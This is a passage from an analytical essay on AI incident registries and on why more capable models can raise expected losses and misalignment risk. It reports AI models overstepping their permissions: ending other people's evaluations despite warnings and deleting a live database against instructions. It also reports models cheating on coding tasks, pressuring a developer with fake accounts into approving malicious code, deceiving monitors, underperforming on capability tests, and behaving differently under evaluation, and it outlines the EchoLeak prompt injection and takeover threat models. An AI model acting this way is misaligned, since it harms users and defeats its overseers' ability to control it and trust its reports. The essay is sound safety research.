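Even if the failure rate does fall, the resulting losses can grow. A simple estimate of the expected loss is:

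expected loss = tasks × failure rate × share uncaught × loss per uncaught failure

Suppose a company replaces one model with a more capable one. The figures are only illustrative.

| | Earlier model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of failures that nobody catches | 10% | 20% |
| Uncaught failures | 2,000 | 10,000 |
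| Loss per uncaught failure | $100 | $500 |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $5 million |

The new model fails a quarter as often, but the total expected loss is 25 times as large. The company uses it more, and the expected loss per task also rises, from 20 cents to 50 cents. Together, the changes other than the failure rate multiply the loss by 100, so the total would go down only if the failure rate fell by more than 99%, to below 0.02%.

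All of those changes could result from the model's improvement. A company uses a better model for more work, checks it less because it is usually right, and gives it wider permissions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives an example of the risk of wide permissions. A researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation running on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it also ended all the similar evaluations that other people were running. A chatbot without access to the server could at worst have given the researcher bad advice.

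If the company instead uses the new model for the same million tasks, with the same checks and permissions, the expected loss falls to $50,000. If it expands to 10 million tasks with those same checks and permissions, the total expected loss rises to $500,000, but the loss per task falls from 20 cents to 5 cents.

Better models can also help catch failures. Anthropic already uses AI to help review changes to its code. If such reviews cut the share of failures that go uncaught to 2%, and backups kept the loss per failure at $100, the expected loss from 10 million tasks would be $100,000, half that with the earlier model.

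It also matters who did the work before. Suppose people used to do the other nine million tasks, with an average loss of $1 per task. The new model has then reduced the total loss from $9.2 million to $5 million. An AI incident registry would show only an increase, because it never included the people's mistakes.

Expected loss can also hide how harm is distributed. Ten thousand losses of $500 have the same expected cost as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 billion. A registry would have thousands of entries for the small losses and most likely none for the large one.

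Severe incidents can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from the company's security tests found three intrusions. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth intrusion. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Those four cases would barely change a total of all the models' failures.

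The formula also assumes that the company controls the uncaught share. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a model can raise the share itself by hiding what it is doing.

### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Some people expect greater capability to fix misalignment as well. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has often heard this view in discussions of an imaginary AI trained to make people happy. While the AI is weak, it tells jokes and buys flowers. Once it is powerful, it keeps each person in a guarded cell on a permanent supply of opiates. People commonly respond that this is a "skill issue", because a smarter AI would know that nobody means this by happiness.

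Soares agrees that it would know, and notes that even GPT-4 could have explained what was wrong with the cells and the opiates. But knowing what people mean by happiness does not make a system pursue it. Training could leave an AI with one concept that it uses to answer questions about happiness and a different one that guides its actions.

Soares contrasts this AI with one that never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as acquiring energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behavior during training but stopped doing so when it became more capable. The developer of the AI with the cells would have to correct what it means by happiness, while the other developer would first have to get the AI to pursue happiness at all. Soares worries that people who lump such problems together will dismiss all of them as a skill issue.

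A registry that mixes capability shortfalls with misbehavior can lead readers to assume, mistakenly, that more capable models will solve both. If most entries in a category describe misread photographs and wrong sums, readers will expect the next generation of models to fix the whole category, including the misbehavior.

Some failures happen because a system lacks knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples without knowing that the operator prefers oranges only needs to learn that preference. But in 2025, METR found that some models cheated on programming tasks while showing awareness that users didn't want them to. Understanding their users better would not, by itself, have made those models behave better.

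Soares's examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how often real systems understand what people want but don't pursue it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", although he remains very worried about future ones. Understanding probably helps with alignment, because a developer can reward a model for following instructions only if the model can tell what they mean. But the developer must also be able to judge whether the model followed them, and that becomes harder as models take on work that people struggle to check.

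### Three mechanisms

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit, explains in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* how gains in capability could raise the risk from misalignment. He gives three mechanisms:

- More capable AIs are more likely to be severely misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. Greenblatt expects such AIs to do more reasoning that nobody can read, and to get more of their ability from kinds of training that make misalignment more likely, such as training on very long tasks.
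- People will use more capable AIs more, give them more access and supervise them less. At present, people limit what AIs can do and check their work, especially where a mistake would be costly.
- More capable AIs are better at causing harm. They could quietly sabotage security or safety research, escape their developer's control, and ultimately compete with people for power.

Only the claim about severe misalignment implies that alignment gets worse as models become more capable. The other mechanisms would operate even if alignment stayed the same, and they could outweigh a modest improvement in alignment. They also resemble the changes in the expected-loss table, where wider use, fewer checks and greater access raised the expected loss despite a lower failure rate.

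Greenblatt roughly estimates the risk at a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is closer to 5% for AIs that speed up the research tenfold, and he guesses 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. These are one researcher's judgments, and he calls them very uncertain. On these estimates, the risk increases a hundredfold over a period when ordinary mistakes would presumably be getting rarer.

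He also expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. If so, the first severely misaligned models would do limited damage because they would still lack the skills or access to do more. He is less confident in this order if people can still read most of what AIs are thinking, because severe misalignment might then become plausible only once AIs are very capable.

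In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues that more capable systems will probably be harder to align. He bases this on faults in systems of the time, such as chatbots that confidently stated falsehoods and game-playing agents that exploited flaws in their scoring. These faults were hard to detect, predict and remedy, and he expects these difficulties to matter more in more powerful systems.

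Dung also observes that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. They seem to have made progress on faults that users would notice. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.7, and that it was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But customers can't complain about deception they never discover, so the commercial incentive is weakest for the kind of misalignment that most worries Greenblatt.

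### A better-aligned model that poses more risk

Claude Mythos Preview shows that a model can be both better aligned and riskier than earlier models. In the model's system card, Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also believed that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

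These statements are compatible because a misaligned action causes harm only if the model attempts it and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the same model, assesses the two separately. Mythos Preview is very good at software engineering and cybersecurity, so it is better at working around restrictions. Anthropic also uses it more autonomously than any earlier model.

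Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000 suitable situations and succeeds 1% of the time. It causes harm in one situation out of 100,000. A new model makes the attempt only one-fifth as often, in one of every 5,000 situations, but succeeds 20% of the time. It therefore causes harm in one situation out of 25,000, four times as often as the older model.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. A developer whose models become more capable while its safety work stays the same will therefore become less safe.

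The "overall" rating doesn't cover every kind of harm, because Anthropic's threat model excludes intentional misuse and "honest mistakes". The February version, for an earlier model, included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. A higher rating for Mythos Preview therefore doesn't show that the model does more harm in total, and it may well do less in ordinary use. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic reports the model takes the same kinds of overeager or mistaken actions as earlier models, but less often than ever before.

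An incident registry has the opposite gap. It contains many visible mistakes and cases of misuse but few if any successful deceptions, because somebody has to notice an event before an editor can record it. Judging whether a new model is safer overall would require combining the two kinds of evidence, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### When weakness is reassuring

METR's review of a later Anthropic report makes the conflict between the two kinds of record clearer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were adequate. They called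 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

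Anthropic has also relied on its models' weaknesses. The first of three key claims in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) was "Weak Reliability on Highly Complex Tasks". The first claim in the August 2026 argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed.

The same shortfall can count as a defect in an incident registry and as a protection in a risk assessment. An agent that forgets what it read a few hours ago will spoil a long programming job, and a registry editor might record the damage as an incident. A risk assessor can treat the same forgetfulness as a reason to think the agent couldn't carry out a secret plan over several weeks. Improving the agent's memory may reduce the number of incidents, but it also removes part of the assessor's case that the risk is low.

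This protection is limited even while it lasts, because an agent that is unreliable at long tasks may still do serious harm in a few minutes. Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

A model could also deliberately fail tests of its ability to deceive or sabotage. The results would look like a capability shortfall, and an assessor might count them as evidence of safety. Mistaking a model that did not do something for one that could not would misclassify one entry in a registry, but in a risk assessment it could lead a company to release a model that it should have kept under restriction.

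Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The ratings are a company's judgments of its own products, and the threat model changed during the year, so they don't measure risk consistently. But if greater capability reduced risk, one would expect the ratings to have fallen.

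METR has also looked at the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that developers can no longer manage the consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, limited capability was already becoming a weaker reason for confidence that the risk was low.

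*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor, covers the August report. It describes an internal model, more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic decided not to release because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The model's greater capability is part of the reason for this entry, while the monitor's other entries often describe systems that were not capable enough.

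### Where capability helps and where it hurts

Greater capability most clearly reduces accidental errors when a system's use stays the same. A better model reading the same hospital scans, with the same doctors checking its work, will probably miss fewer tumors. The same is true of software that detects intruders or flags urgent patients. In these cases, fewer failures mean less risk.

Whether more capable agents are safer on live systems depends on how much a company widens their permissions and relaxes its checks as they improve. Accidents are unlikely to disappear, since people will give better agents longer jobs, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer. A company can still be safer overall if its backups and limits improve along with its models.

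The overall effect on misuse is harder to judge. A more capable model helps scammers and hackers, but the same skill that finds a software flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's maintainers. The balance depends on who gets access first and how quickly the maintainers can act. Capability gains alone do not reduce the risk of misuse, because the model is doing what its user wants.

For deception and sabotage, greater capability increases the risk unless alignment or safeguards improve enough to compensate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how, during the UK AI Security Institute's security exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. A much weaker model would probably have failed at some point. But the exercise doesn't represent ordinary use because,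 as Anthropic notes, the model ran without the cyber safeguards the company puts on its general releases.

Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognizing that they were being tested. An improvement from training would probably carry over to real use, but a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might behave worse elsewhere.

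Simulated tests have the same weakness. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments in which advanced models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The experiments show that models can do these things, but models may do them more or less often in real use than in the simulations.

There is little evidence about whether more capable models are more likely to try to undermine human control when they think they could succeed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring this. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the models' behavior in general or only on the benchmarks.

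Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a fall in recorded misbehavior could mean that models are behaving better, or only that they recognize more of the tests.

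## Four ways to keep the record

A developer can sometimes test whether a model behaved well only because it recognized an evaluation, but the editor of an incident registry, working from a news story, almost never can. A registry therefore has to work even when nobody knows why a system failed. The four designs differ mainly in how much they depend on knowing the cause.

| | What it admits | Who judges the cause | If the cause is unknown | If investigators revise the cause |
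|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and near harm only | Events that hurt someone or nearly did | Nobody has to | No effect | No effect |
| Everything together | Any failure | Nobody has to | No effect | No effect |
| Two registers | Capability shortfalls in one, safety incidents in the other | An editor, before filing | The entry may have no clear home | The entry may move, changing both totals |
| One register with separate fields | Whatever its admission rule allows | An editor or investigator, after filing | The editor enters "unknown" | The field changes and the entry stays |

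If there are two registers, editors need a rule for events that fit both. A chatbot's invented citations are a capability shortfall, on the most obvious reading, but they also do harm. If editors sort events by cause, the citations go in the shortfall register, and anyone who reads only the safety register will miss them. It is better to sort by harm first, so that the safety register takes everything that caused or nearly caused harm, plus harmless misbehavior, and the shortfall register takes only harmless shortfalls. Editors then need to know the cause only when an event neither caused nor nearly caused harm.

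A register with a separate field for cause still needs a rule for which events to include. Without one, it could include every arithmetic error or only deaths. A reasonable rule would include harm, near harm, and two kinds of harmless failure: those that would probably hurt someone if they recurred across all of a system's users, and those that defeat a safeguard. The table applies this rule to the five test cases.

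| | Harm and near harm only | Everything together | Two registers, cause first | Two registers, harm first | Separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a benchmark | Out | In | Shortfall | Shortfall | Usually out |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Out | In | Shortfall, unless it could tell it was guessing | Shortfall, unless it could tell it was guessing | In if the subject is dangerous; no harm, cause unknown |
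| A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented | In | In | Shortfall | Safety | In; harm, probably could not |
| A coding agent deletes a live database despite instructions | In | In | Unclear | Safety | In; harm, cause unknown |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring | Out | In | Safety | Safety | In; no harm, could and did not |

### Harmless failures as warnings

The main argument for including harmless failures is that they can warn of harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A register of harm alone would leave out most of this evidence.

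Neither figure concerns AI, and the hospital reports covered only events that somebody had already judged worth reporting as safety incidents. The study therefore supports recording harmless events that look dangerous, which is a much smaller group than all mistakes.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs in that group. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists the event as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. A register limited to harm and near harm would probably have left it out until someone used the flaw to steal data.

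The warning was useful even though outsiders still can't classify the failure. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Copilot may have been unable to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public doesn't have the activity logs and record of the model's reasoning needed to tell which happened.

A harmless failure is a warning only of similar failures. A chatbot that invents a film's release date might also invent a drug dose, but a wrong sum is no evidence that a model will deceive its monitors.

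Missing information is another reason not to make admission depend on cause. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) distinguish facts an editor cannot obtain from facts nobody can recover, for example because they were never logged or the logs were destroyed. They expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not establish how the safeguards performed, and the agent's tool access is listed as "unknown" in every record.

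### Volume

The strongest objection to a single list is that trivial reports will bury serious ones. Wei and Heim warn that reports of potential problems can overwhelm a system, especially if most are product complaints.

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 reports a month, 100 of them serious, and its editors have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the serious ones. Suppose instead that the form asks a few questions about danger, and the answers move 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the rest to the front of the queue. The editors will then have 585 reports to read first (90 serious and 495 others).

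The number of reports is therefore a good argument against an unsorted list, but a weak one if someone sorts the reports as they arrive. The sorting depends on the questions on the form. If the only question were whether anyone was hurt, the case of the deceived monitor would rank near the bottom, alongside the arithmetic errors.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a reporting system that sorts reports as they arrive, drawing on Longpre's 2025 work on reporting AI flaws. They use "flaw" to mean a set of conditions or behaviors that allows an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has caused harm yet. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that some accept only security vulnerabilities or only incidents, and that the number of fields ranges from 7 to 53.

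FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Those who answer yes to the last question receive guidance on where to take the matter, because even possessing such material can be illegal. The other answers determine which questions come next. A short report needs 6 fields and a full one has up to 30. Reporters can send a report to several developers, databases and government agencies at once.

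None of the opening questions is about why the system failed. This is sensible because users can often tell whether someone was hurt, but rarely whether the model could have done better. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early prototypes on real flaws, and the testers complained about missing "unknown" options, among other things. The team has not yet compared the system with existing ones on how many people report or how quickly recipients sort the reports.

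Supporters of separation are also right that rates lose their meaning in a mixed list, but keeping two registers would not fix this. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. The figure depends heavily on who publishes, and both registers would still have that problem if the records were divided by cause.

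### Remedies

Different causes need different remedies, which seems to favor recording them separately. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways that AI leads to harm, based on a study of more than 200 incidents and checked against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it is used in the wrong setting. Better security does not prevent integration harm, for example, and testing a model more thoroughly does not make its human supervisors more attentive.

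But one event often has several causes. In one of Hoffmann's cases, a company that tested immigrants' English for UK visas used voice recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take the test. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The company declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed, which happened for more than half of the flagged tests. The government canceled thousands of visas and began deportations.

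The software apparently could not do its job, and the obvious remedy was to fix or withdraw it. The reviewers needed a different remedy, such as a routine check of the overall results, which would have shown that almost nobody was passing the software's test. An editor with two registers would have to pick one cause or enter the case twice. Because different causes need different remedies, there is good reason to record the causes of each case and to allow more than one, but this doesn't require separate registers.

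### Do people agree on the cause?

Keeping two registers and using separate fields both rely on people classifying causes consistently. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested this kind of classification on math problems. Twelve models attempted the problems in eleven languages. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, also checked all the models' answers for evidence of each type of failure. In one type, the model notices an important detail, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it.

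Native speakers then judged 179 of the answers. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.09 on whether a wrong answer showed this type of failure. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, leaving out cases they found unclear. Most of the disagreement with the inspector had come from the wording of its instructions, since its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it received the same instructions as the people.

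Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one type, but the classifier assigned each failure only one label. The dropped-detail type therefore made up anywhere from 26% to 76% of all failures, depending on the order in which the classifier checked for the types. A registry that allows one cause per entry could produce a similarly arbitrary trend just by reordering its instructions to editors.

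Some of the apparent failures occurred because the Bengali and Chinese versions of certain problems lacked an essential clause, so the expected answers no longer matched the questions. The inspector classified many of the resulting wrong answers as reasoning failures.

Other tests have gone better. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 incidents from live AI services into four causes, such as infrastructure failures and wrongly configured models. When they relabeled 31 of the incidents, the new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time (0.89 on the same scale). They had written a rulebook and revised it after early disagreements. It also helps that a misconfigured model is fairly concrete.

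In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a Meta engineer independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on every one. Invented legal citations and advice could be classified by mechanism (hallucination) or by consequence (legal liability), and both people chose the consequence. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on causes. The example also shows why a registry should record cause and outcome in separate fields.

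None of these tests asked people to judge whether a system failed because it lacked the ability or despite having it. That judgment is probably harder than finding a misconfigured model, and we can't assume that editors could make it reliably from news reports.

### Who gains from the label

People who report failures often have an interest in how those failures are labeled. A developer may prefer to call misbehavior a bug, which sounds fixable and does not suggest that the model is untrustworthy, while a critic may want a bug recorded as misbehavior because that attracts more attention.

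Experience in the car industry suggests that companies exploit unclear categories. According to Wei and Heim, when the US road safety agency was vague about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and said the problems were unrelated to safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems the agency had identified.

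They also describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from a duty to notify. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. If a company had to report harmless misbehavior but not harmless bugs, it would be similarly tempted to classify misbehavior as a bug.

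Liability adds to the problem because a company's written record of harm may become evidence against it in court, as Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. A developer may therefore choose the word "bug" as much on its lawyers' advice as on its engineers' findings.

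Critics' incentives are less well documented, but Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing events. Curators can also have conflicts of interest. *The Agent Incident Registry* discloses that its authors' employer sells security products for AI agents, which could affect what they collect and how they label it.

Keeping two registers gives people the strongest reason to argue about cause, because the label can decide whether an event is recorded as a safety incident at all. With separate fields, the entry stays where it is even if people dispute its label. A register of harm and near harm includes events whatever their cause, but it gives companies more reason to deny that anyone was harmed.

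### Independent review and provisional labels

Independent reviewers would help if they could see the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* compares three kinds of record keeper. Public databases lack the logs needed to establish a cause. Developers have the logs, but no outsider checks their analysis. Governments can demand the information, though their staff may lack the expertise to use it.

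A reviewer who arrives three months after an event might find no record of it. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for some violations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. The paper recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary.

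A review also has to be independent. A second person checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the existing labels, so the paper reports no measure of agreement. Such a check can catch omissions, but a reviewer who sees "accident" already filled in may be inclined to leave it.

Companies may decline to join a voluntary scheme. NASA's confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation inspired a similar one for US railroads, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined.

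Provisional labels take less work. One set of annotations in the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and editors can change the label as evidence arrives. Paeth and colleagues recommend this approach because it lets users decide whether to count the uncertain cases.

The Agent Incident Registry flags 113 records as "debatable" because it is arguable whether the agent itself acted. As labeled, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. Depending on how the debatable cases are decided, that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. A registry could publish the share of misbehavior as a range in the same way. The range would often be wide, but a single number would hide the uncertainty.

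Sidhu and colleagues offer a template for the reports. The reporter describes what the system did without explaining it, and lists suspected contributing factors in a separate section, where "unknown" is an option. Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and reports on the same event share a number. A registry that had used such a template for Anthropic's security-test intrusions could have added the company's revised explanation without refiling anything.

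Provisional labels work only if someone reviews them later. For most minor events nobody will, so "potential" will in effect be permanent. Editors should therefore save follow-up for severe events and for cases where knowing the cause would change what people do next.

### What the fields could contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* supplies the most detailed list of possible causes. Its system factors include training data, learning methods, standing instructions from the developer, and the software that connects a model to its tools. Its contextual factors include unclear tasks, excessive access and malicious text. It divides "cognitive errors" among four functions, and the Replit deletion could have involved any of them:

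- Observation: the agent overlooked the instruction not to change anything.
- Understanding: it took empty query results to mean that the database was broken.
- Decision-making: it put repairing the database ahead of obeying the instruction.
- Action: it meant to run a harmless command and ran a destructive one.

The list is useful for finding remedies, but it does not separate shortfalls from misbehavior. The paper counts both overlooking crucial information and manipulating a user into buying a product as cognitive errors. It lists both forgetting a goal and prioritizing the wrong one under decision-making.

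A registry could record the two conditions of the Codex test, which are whether the system could have done what its user wanted and whether it could tell that the user wanted it. Each condition would have its own field for "yes", "no" or "unknown", with a note of the evidence. For the Replit deletion, an editor could enter "yes" for the first, since leaving a database alone takes no skill, and "unknown" for the second. This is more informative than "cause unknown", and an investigator would know what to look for. It also makes the label harder to misuse, because a developer who calls an event a bug has to say which condition failed.

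The Agent Incident Registry shows that separate fields are practical on a modest scale. Its curator and reviewer used separate fields to record who or what acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone suffered real harm. They recorded the Replit deletion as real harm. They classed the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several commands without approval but within a task its user had assigned. However, the fields the paper describes do not include either Codex condition. The registry's category for failures without an attacker contains 92 records, and an agent that misunderstood its task could appear there alongside one that disobeyed.

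### The best design for each purpose

For public statistics, a register of harm and near harm is the best basis for the headline number, because editors agree more readily on what happened than on why, and the total stays the same if an explanation later changes. Editors can also record causes, and publish the counts by cause as ranges where many entries are uncertain. Judging whether AI is becoming safer would also require a measure of how much AI is used.

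A legal duty also works best when it depends mainly on outcomes. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could report severe AI incidents soon after discovering them and add the results of their investigation later. The European Commission's draft template follows this pattern, with a likely cause given at first and a definitive one in the final report.

California's deception clause is harder to fit into this pattern, because a company must judge its model's conduct before it knows whether it has to report. Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever the developer's monitoring misses a dangerous action by a model, and let the cause be determined later. Regulators would receive more reports of ordinary monitoring failures, but companies would have less to gain from calling deception a bug.

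McGregor proposes a different separation, with governments collecting AI security incidents first. Officials already have procedures for security data, and companies resist less because the data isn't a list of harms they have caused. This may well be the easiest place to start. But a security register would omit the Replit deletion and the invented citations, since nobody attacked either system, so it could not replace a general record of AI failures.

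Engineers repairing a product need a record of nearly everything, including failed tests and wrong answers that nobody used. It makes sense to keep that record inside the company, which has the logs and can manage a large number of minor reports. McGregor recommends that companies have their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer but leave the public with less information, so an internal record should add to outside reporting, not replace it.

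Alignment researchers have the most to gain from separate fields. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, all of which involve instructions planted by an attacker. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish, and 87 of them did real harm. Because the registry records attackers and outcomes separately, researchers could see that the tests omit such failures.

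They also need harmless shortfalls recorded in the same register as harmless misbehavior, at least for safeguards and other dangerous uses. Without both, they could not test whether deception is a better warning of catastrophe than incompetence, which is the prediction behind California's law.
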